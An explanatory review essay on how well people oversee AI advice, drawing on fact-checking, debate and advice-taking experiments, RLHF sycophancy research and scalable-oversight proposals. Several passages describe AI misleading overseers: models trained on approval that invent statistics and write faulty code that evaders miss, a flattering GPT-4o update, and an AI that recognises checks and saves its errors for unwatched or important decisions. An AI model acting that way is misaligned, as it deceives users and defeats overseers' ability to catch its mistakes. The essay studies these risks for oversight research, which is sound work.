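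The method can't catch errors that the AI makes confidently. The AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it decided alone, and people who saw its evidence were wrong on about 43 of the 280 they decided. So roughly three-quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that no person reviewed. A deliberately misleading AI could avoid human review by being consistent. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

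### What to show the person who checks

Jain and colleagues used the doubtful sentences to find out which parts of the AI's work help people. They tested ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group had no AI help, eight saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and one saw a debate. All the assisted groups read warnings that the AI could be misleading.

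Showing people quotations and search results, without reasoning or a verdict, worked best. The table compares this with giving no help and with showing everything except the confidence score. The last row's figure for wrong verdicts is calculated from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.

| What raters saw | Raters right when the AI was right | Raters right when the AI was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
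| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | about 0.95 |

Raters with no AI help had a d′ above zero because they could partly work out the truth for themselves. The quotations raised d′ further, significantly improving accuracy when the AI was right and making no significant difference when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

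The AI's verdicts seem to have misled raters most when they were shown with something that made them more convincing. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict with either reasoning or a confidence score did significantly worse than unaided raters, while those who saw only the verdict did not. Search results without selected quotations had no detectable effect, perhaps because raters ignored them or could have found the same pages themselves.

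These results fit the idea that people discount advice partly because they can't see the reasons for it. A quotation gives raters a reason they can check instead of a verdict to copy. But the experiments don't establish this, because the advisor's reasoning also gives raters reasons, and showing it with a verdict increased over-reliance.

The advantage of quotations is also less certain than the table suggests. Raters given quotations were significantly more accurate overall than unaided raters (73.3% versus 67.3%), but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. Even if none of the nine had any effect, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one comparison looked significant. Quotations also didn't do significantly better than most of the other kinds of help. When the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy, raters with quotations did not score significantly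 higher than those without help (72.4% versus 68.9%).

### As raters get better

The benefit of AI help disappeared in a later round with raters from the same pool, who by then had more practice. Unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the doubtful sentences, quotations no longer affected accuracy significantly, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made raters significantly less accurate than working alone.

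Better raters lose more by following a weak advisor. But when an AI improves faster than the people overseeing it, their own judgment becomes less useful and deferring to the AI becomes more useful. The best form of help may therefore change from one year to the next as the raters and the model change.

Practice may also have contributed to the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The unaided verdicts behind the 89.3% came from the first round, while the verdicts with quotations came from a later round open to everyone who had already taken part. When practised raters judged the doubtful sentences without help, the combined accuracy was 90.3%. So perhaps half of the two-point improvement came from practice, though the rounds also differed in other ways, including the number of verdicts per sentence.

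### Debate from 2022 to 2024

Quotations help people only if they can draw the right conclusion from them. Debate is meant to make that easier, but the early results were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about stories they hadn't fully read. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used AI debaters with the same kind of hidden text. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while stronger consultants made judges less accurate because judges agreed with those consultants more often. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues used AI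 judges and found that debate had no consistent advantage over answering directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

An oversight method can beat consultancy more easily than it can beat deference to an ordinary AI model. In these experiments, the consultant usually argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees gets 50% right. An ordinary model gives its own best answer, and a judge who copies it may get 75% or 95% right. Researchers call consultancy "open" when the model chooses which answer to argue for. When Recchia and colleagues wrote, they knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

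### Debate with human judges in 2026

Carro and colleagues published the largest of these tests with people, five experiments with 507 participants in total, in October 2026. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about scientific and technological developments, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose the statement they believed, rated their confidence, and then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and participants then chose again. In the consultancy experiment, participants instead questioned a single copy, which defended either the true or the false statement.

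People who judged a debate alone improved significantly, from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. In two other experiments, people also gave a verdict straight after the debate, before discussing it with other people or AI models. The table includes those verdicts.

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
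| Read a debate and judged alone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Read a debate before talking to other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Read a debate before talking to AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The headline gain of 16 percentage points probably overstates the effect, because the group that judged alone happened to start unusually low, below the 50% expected from guessing, and had more room to rise. Across all three debate groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of ten points. Chance is unlikely to explain this gain, since 58 people changed to the right answer and only 25 changed to the wrong one.

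Debate seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. About 35% of those who were wrong at first adopted the right answer, and 16% of those who were right adopted the wrong one, which gives a d′ of 0.6. That is somewhat better than the 0.43 for people who disagreed with AI advice in *Beyond AI advice*, although the tasks differ. People who questioned a consultant changed their minds more often, but they were as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one.

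Consultancy also raised people's confidence the most, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, but did not make them more accurate. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68 among people who judged alone. An overseer who has questioned a single persuasive AI may therefore feel well informed without judging any more accurately.

People still held on to their first answers. Nearly two-thirds of those who began with the wrong statement kept it after reading a debate in which one side argued for the right one. Among people who judged alone and started with a false belief about the general topic, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. This resembles egocentric discounting, although these readers also had an AI giving them reasons to keep their mistaken view.

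People were much less accurate with debate than they would have been if they had deferred to an honest AI. Five well-known models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right statement between 84% and 93% of the time without any debate. But debate is meant for cases where people can't count on a model's honesty, and in this experiment one of the two debaters always argued for something false.

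### Pooling verdicts on a debate

Carro and colleagues got the highest human accuracy by combining people's verdicts. They sorted existing participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, rather than running a separate voting experiment. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

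Most of this advantage is what arithmetic predicts. If three people are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p at 58.6%, the average after a debate, the formula gives 63%, almost exactly the result for simple voting. Under the same formula, groups are less accurate than individuals when p is below 50%, so voting increased the benefit of debate but couldn't have replaced it. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups than simple voting did. Weighting could help because people who were more confident after a debate were also right more often. In the researchers' analysis, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of at least 85.

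Voting can't remove errors that most of the group shares. When most members started with a false belief about the general topic, the majority was right only 42% of the time after the debate. Letting people talk to one another didn't improve accuracy either. It was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### Why debate did not help the fact-checkers

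In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw a debate judged 64.9% of the doubtful sentences correctly, compared with 67.3% for raters with no help, but the difference was not significant. Debate didn't make raters less accurate when the AI's main verdict was wrong, so it avoided the over-reliance that a single verdict with reasoning had caused. But it didn't help them when the AI was right either.

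Jain and colleagues suggest two causes. They had not trained their AI to argue for both sides, and the debate contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, so raters may have stopped reading. The format also barely resembled a debate, because raters saw one complete fact-check for each verdict and neither side answered the other. In Carro's study, debaters had three short turns and could attack what the opponent had just said.

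Carro's participants also needed more information from a debate than the fact-checkers did. They were close to guessing and couldn't look anything up, whereas the fact-checkers could search the web and were already right two-thirds of the time. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges missing information, which would also explain why hidden texts mattered in the earlier experiments.

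No one had trained Carro's debaters to persuade human judges. Models rewarded for winning debates might learn to exploit people's habits as well as to argue better. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

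## Whether the laboratory results carry over to AI oversight

The experiments suggest a pessimistic argument about people who oversee AI that knows more than they do:

1. An overseer is in much the same position as a judge in an advice experiment.
2. Judges who know less than their advisor are poor at telling right advice from wrong.
3. They get better at it only if they learn afterwards whether the advice was right.
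4. Oversight matters most on tasks where nobody can tell them that.
5. Overseers will therefore often approve wrong advice.

The conclusion also depends on overseers accepting most of the AI's outputs. An overseer who rejects nearly everything lets few mistakes through, but an organisation that has paid for a capable AI is unlikely to tolerate this. The conclusion is about the share of wrong outputs that people approve, not the number. If an AI is wrong once in 10,000 answers, even someone who approves everything will rarely approve a mistake.

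### Trained overseers

Most participants in advice experiments are students or members of the public, while a hospital or software company would use trained staff to oversee AI. This difference is a reason to doubt that overseers resemble the judges in these experiments.

The evidence from professionals is thin and mixed. Experienced radiologists resist wrong AI advice better than novices but also ignore more correct advice, so they may just be harder to persuade. In a 2022 study by Pálfi and colleagues, general practitioners read realistic descriptions of patients, estimated the chance of cancer, saw an algorithm's estimate and answered again. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) reports that these doctors gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.54, well above the 0.39 typical of laboratory studies. The algorithm had been validated, so it may have deserved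 more weight, and an average can't show whether the doctors noticed when it was wrong. Experts don't always dismiss advice, either. In a 1997 study by Harvey and Fischer, even experienced participants gave some weight to advice from novices, perhaps because people are reluctant to reject help.

The experts who checked ratings of teaching videos had a d′ of about 1.1, higher than most of the lay groups described so far, so training probably helps. But those experts understood the task at least as well as the AI did. A radiologist who oversees an AI that reads scans better than any radiologist knows less than the AI, so the premise about less knowledgeable judges applies to professionals too.

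### Large stakes

A second objection to the comparison with judges is that people might take more care when a mistake is expensive. Løhre and Halkjelsvik tested this with five seasons of a Norwegian television game show whose format matches the standard advice experiment. A contestant estimates, for example, how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours, and wins the round by coming closer than the average guess of the viewers, usually more than 200,000 people. Three times per game, the contestant can ask for an estimate from friends or family, from celebrities in the studio, or from viewers in their home town, and then revise their own. Contestants can win up to about $10,000, and the average amount at stake in the final round was about a month's salary.

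The 49 contestants gave advice an average weight of 0.58. They adopted it outright 22% of the time and ignored it 12% of the time, whereas judges in several laboratory studies ignored it 25% to 60% of the time. Contestants may have ignored advice less often for reasons other than the money, since they had asked for it, often from people sitting in the same studio, and the questions were hard. In the final round, contestants playing for larger sums gave advice no more weight than those playing for smaller ones.

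Taking more advice did not make them more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average error after advice was 22 points. It would have been the same if they had always ignored the advice or always copied it, and 21 if they had always averaged it with their own estimate. Averaging would have helped little because contestants and their advisors erred in the same direction in 117 of 147 cases. Contestants who could tell which of the two estimates was closer should have beaten all three fixed policies.

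High stakes seem to affect how much advice people take more than how well they choose it. One game show isn't enough to establish this, but a laboratory result is consistent with it. Freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident in the wrong ones, even though they were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

### Longer tasks

Laboratory questions are also short and artificial. Those freelancers had about 20 minutes for each question, whereas a company could give a reviewer a week with a single program. More time helps when it yields more evidence, for instance when the reviewer can run the program on thousands of inputs. It helps less when the reviewer doesn't recognise the evidence they find, which was the freelancers' problem. AISI considers the value of extra time an open question, partly because raters who take longer on each output supply less training data.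 So the objection may be right for some kinds of work, but the existing experiments are too short to show which.

### Institutions instead of individuals

An organisation doesn't have to rely on one person's judgment. The blogger yondonfu points out in *Supervising unreliable experts* that companies already supervise workers who know more than their managers, and that much of the world economy depends on their doing so successfully. Companies can divide the work among specialists, have several people check the same output, and audit a sample thoroughly. If people will oversee AI this way, then a person judging alone in a laboratory is the wrong model, even if the experiments describe that person's judgment accurately.

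Suppose each reviewer flags 44% of an AI's errors and 10% of its right answers, as the experts on teaching videos did, and the organisation stops any output that at least one reviewer flags. The table shows the results for two cases. In the first, reviewers miss errors independently. In the second, no reviewer can detect half of the errors, and each reviewer catches 88% of the rest.

| Reviewers | Errors caught, independent misses | Errors caught, half invisible to all | Right answers stopped |
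|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 10% |
| 3 | 82% | 50% | 27% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 50% | 65% |

The reviewers in the two middle columns are equally good individually, but adding more of them helps a great deal in one case and barely helps in the other. The institutional objection therefore depends on how much the reviewers' blind spots overlap.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect many shared errors. It is about AI agents that do AI safety research, but most of its reasons apply more widely. Training against human review leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents also make different mistakes from people, so experience with human experts is a poor guide, and some of their arguments may be beyond anyone's ability to evaluate. AI outputs may also be more alike than the work of different people, because the models share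 weights, data and training methods, and a second copy of the same model doesn't provide an independent opinion. The paper's online post adds that existing oversight methods such as debate have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

The best reason to doubt that laboratory results transfer directly is still that institutions can do things no participant in an advice experiment could. They can look for reviewers with different training and pay for a slow, expensive investigation of a few outputs.

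### Knowing less and learning without feedback

The premise that less knowledgeable judges discriminate poorly also has exceptions, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people can factor a large number, for example, but anyone with a calculator can check proposed factors by multiplying them. The fact-checkers who received quotations with the AI's claims reached a d′ of about 1.2, while people who only heard an AI argue had a d′ of about 0.3. How well people judge advice therefore depends on whether they get something they can check, as well as on what they know. Even a d′ of 1.2 is far below the break-even condition when the AI is right 95% of the time and the overseer 60%.

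People can improve without ground-truth feedback, though these improvements have so far been modest. Jones and colleagues found that people needed such feedback to learn to distrust an AI that was always wrong, but debates and quotations helped people judge single answers without it. The claim that people improve only with ground-truth feedback is therefore too strong, but the modest size of the improvements without it is enough to support the pessimistic conclusion.

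People's judgment adds least on tasks that test suites and proof checkers cover, and is needed for whatever the tests leave out. So although these tools now cover important work, that doesn't undermine the premise that oversight matters most where feedback is missing. The lack of feedback also does harm earlier, during training, because a developer who can't reward correct answers has to reward answers that people approve of.

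### Discounting as protection against bad advisors

Laboratory advice usually comes from an honest advisor or is an estimate that an earlier participant gave in good faith, but an AI advisor might not be honest. Jaquiery argues in *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* that people discount advice because advisors outside the laboratory are sometimes dishonest, careless or hard to understand. Discounting advice could then be sensible in ordinary life even if it reduces accuracy in an experiment.

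Jaquiery tested this idea with a simulation of evolution. Each generation had 1,000 agents, and each agent made 60 decisions. For every decision, the agent formed an estimate, received another agent's estimate, and mixed the two using a fixed, inherited weight. Agents with more accurate answers had more offspring, and the weight occasionally changed slightly from parent to child. The agents never learned the right answers and couldn't tell good advisors from bad ones. Jaquiery ran 100 generations in each of three settings.

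- **Misleading advice.** An advisor occasionally gave an answer far off on the wrong side of the truth.
- **Careless advice.** Advisors put less effort into advice than into their own estimates. About 30% more noise in the advice was enough for agents to evolve a weight of 0.7 to 0.8 on their own estimates, as people often show in experiments.
- **Misunderstood confidence.** All agents were honest and equally able, but some expressed the same degree of confidence more strongly than others.

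Agents evolved to favour their own estimates in all three cases. Jaquiery reports that when 0.6% to 0.9% of advice was misleading, agents evolved to put a weight of 0.7 to 0.8 on their own estimates. Those percentages look too low. If all agents are equally accurate, the best weight is about 0.53 when 0.9% of advice is misleading, and it reaches 0.7 only when about a tenth of advice is misleading. The direction of the result doesn't depend on the exact rate.

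A simulation can show that discounting advice would be useful, but not that people discount it for this reason. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery therefore told participants that an advisor might mislead them. They placed a marker on a timeline to date historical events, saw an advisor's marker, rated the advice as honest, possibly deceptive or deceptive, and answered again. The instructions said that one advisor always gave the best advice possible and that the other sometimes tried to lead people away from the correct answer, but the same procedure generated both advisors' advice. A second experiment replaced the two advisors with two groups of changing advisors.

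| | Two advisors (17 people) | Two groups of advisors (46 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice rated honest | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Weight on advice rated possibly deceptive | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Weight on advice rated deceptive | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Advice rated honest, from a trusted source | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Advice rated honest, from a suspect source | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Participants were more suspicious of the advisor they had been warned about, and gave that advisor's advice less weight even when they rated it as honest. The samples were small, and the second experiment provides weak evidence for this last difference. Watson and Morgan found a similar response in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* when the advisor had a real motive to lie. In their online two-player game, competition encouraged dishonest advice and reduced its influence.

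Jaquiery also describes an experiment in which Soll and Mannes secretly swapped the labels on some questions, so that the advice was shown as the person's own first estimate and that estimate was shown as advice. People favoured the number labelled as theirs. This fits the idea that people trust themselves as a source, and counts against the idea that they discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer.

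These results show that a warning can make overseers more cautious about accepting advice. They don't show that people can detect a misleading advisor, because none of the advice in Jaquiery's two experiments was deliberately misleading. Participants were more likely to call advice deceptive when it was far from their own estimate. In the first experiment, though, the advice was off by about 8 years on average and their own first answers by about 19, so a large gap usually meant that their own answer was wrong.

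The wariness that protects people from misleading advice may also not arise with an AI advisor. People become wary when they see a reason for someone to mislead them, and a polite, agreeable AI model gives few signs of one.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

An AI can mislead people without intending to, because training on human ratings rewards whatever raters approve of. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and training makes the AI more likely to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

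Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training strengthens a bad habit. Their example is an AI that agrees with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to other habits too. In an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, so

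new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

The gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting the user. Suppose the AI agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training.

| Training pressure (β) | Agrees after training if agreeing scores 1 higher | If correcting scores 1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |

The same procedure can therefore make an AI more or less honest, depending on which answers people prefer. Training has little effect on questions where the AI almost never agreed with the false belief before training. When scores vary among the agreeing answers and among the correcting ones, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise the rate of agreement even if correcting answers score higher on average. Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing answers received higher rewards than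 correcting ones on a substantial share of questions in standard test sets.

People sometimes prefer answers for the wrong reasons. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. It also mentions that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had become so flattering that it was unreliable. An AI that learns to make its mistakes look right is a greater worry for oversight, because flattery is fairly easy to notice.

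### The 2024 experiment and its critics

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human evaluators. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct decisions and compared their verdicts on outputs from before and after RLHF.

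| Task and source of reward | Rise in outputs approved | Evaluators' error rate, before / after | Wrong outputs approved, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Stories, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

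People approved a larger share of the models' answers, although the answers hardly became more correct. In one of the story conditions, evaluators were less accurate than chance. The trained models invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

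Later work has put the main interpretation in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the model usually received only the beginning of each story during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Training could therefore teach the model little except how to sound right, because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it.

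Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general user preferences as the reward, but gave both models the full story and used a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but think the original experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in normal training.

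*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that truncating long texts is common in training, and that they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

Evaluators did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, and the dispute doesn't change that. It is still uncertain whether ordinary training would produce such models. The case most like overseeing a capable AI is one in which the model can find the right answer but the rater can't check it, and neither team tested it. In the original experiment, neither the model nor the reward model had the story, and in the corrected one both did. Giving the story only to the model would show whether training then favours true answers or only ones that sound true.

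The results are clearer when AI is deliberately selected for persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with people in Britain, in experiments with 76,977 participants. In one method, a reward model predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind, and the AI sent the reply with the highest prediction. This increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points for open-source models and by about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained extensively. Telling the AI to use facts and evidence also made it more persuasive, and each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less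 accurate. Although these experiments tested political opinions rather than yes-or-no questions with a right answer, and the researchers wanted the models to persuade, they show that selecting for persuasion can make a model more persuasive and less accurate.

### Checks that an AI can recognise

Ground-truth feedback can't expose an AI that recognises when it is being checked and is reliable only then. Even 3,000 perfect results wouldn't change the odds that an AI is of this kind rather than one that is always reliable.

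The overseer can respond by making the checks hard to recognise. If the AI can't tell which outputs will be checked, it can't save its mistakes for the others. If it recognises 90% of the checks, only about 30 of 300 clean results are evidence about its unwatched work, and the upper bound on the error rate for that work rises from 1% to about 9.5%. The pessimistic argument assumes that judges with feedback will learn whom to trust, which is too optimistic in this situation.

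The alignment team at UK AISI raised a related problem in a 2025 research agenda. Mathematical theories of learning sometimes guarantee that a trained system will succeed in all but a small share of cases. They usually treat those failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced AI might choose where to fail. An error rate of one in a thousand is much more dangerous if the AI can save its errors for the most important decisions.

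### A contest that honesty wins

The main optimistic argument, from the same agenda, is that people don't have to recognise every wrong answer if developers can train an AI through a contest, such as debate, in which the winning strategy is to answer honestly and accurately. This requires a method that makes true claims easier to defend than false ones.

Training adds up many verdicts, so a small advantage for the truth could be enough. After the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, people were right 58.6% of the time, and training on many such verdicts would on average favour honesty. Defenders of debate can therefore accept that a single judge is poor at telling which side is right. They reject the premise that only ground-truth feedback can improve matters, because they expect the opponent's criticism to partly substitute for it.

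According to UK AISI, a developer who relied on this argument would have to defend four claims: that the models have learned to play the game well, that playing it well means giving correct answers, that the AI will behave the same way after release, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. The last claim might not hold, because an AI could choose where to fail.

The claim that good play in a debate leads to correct answers is also in doubt. In what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater builds a long argument out of many plausible steps, with a flaw that the honest debater can't find in a reasonable time. According to AISI's cognitive science agenda, this problem has already appeared with human debaters. In trials that OpenAI ran around 2020, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find.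 AISI researchers have since designed prover-estimator debate, which avoids the problem under certain conditions, but the agenda lists testing it on people as future work.

To test whether an oversight method works, researchers usually need questions that some expert can answer, and UK AISI warns that those questions may be unusually easy to oversee. A method could pass every such test and fail on questions that no expert can answer.

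### Designing around human error

For training to work, judges must also favor the true side more often than the false one on each kind of question, not just on average. Among Carro's participants who judged alone and began with a false belief about the topic, only 44% were right after the debate. A thousand verdicts from people like them would reward the false side about 560 times, and adding more verdicts would reinforce the error.

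UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) proposes a debate rule to handle such mistakes. Hilton and Irving assume that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice defends a claim, Bob attacks it, and a person answers the smaller questions on which their dispute depends. Bob may choose up to a share ε of these questions and replace the person's answers with any he likes. Alice wins only if her argument still holds after these changes.

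Bob can overturn Alice's argument if it rests on one human judgment, but if she has several separate lines of argument, he may not be able to reject enough answers to defeat them all. A few hidden human errors couldn't have produced a claim that passes this test. When Bob succeeds, the system can report that it is uncertain instead of giving an answer that may rest on a mistake.

Hilton and Irving accept that human judgment has systematic faults and that overseers can't find them all. But they argue that people won't necessarily approve wrong advice often if these faults rarely cause errors on the small questions people have to answer.

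How rare the errors are depends on which questions one counts. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters who have learned to win could steer half of the discussion towards that 1%. Hilton and Irving recognise this problem. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask people, but they still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

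A reader of the proposal objected that Bob could use his allowance to reject every answer that bears on a specialised subject, since any such subject is a tiny share of all possible questions. Alice might then be unable to establish anything about, say, one particular program, even when she is right. The allowance therefore has to be large enough to stop hidden errors from getting through, but small enough that the method can still prove something useful.

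Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply was to have larger teams with more expertise and time answer some of the questions again, to partially check the original judgments. The other was to raise ε until the method stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This would give roughly the largest allowance for error that still permits progress, but it might not cover the errors people actually make.
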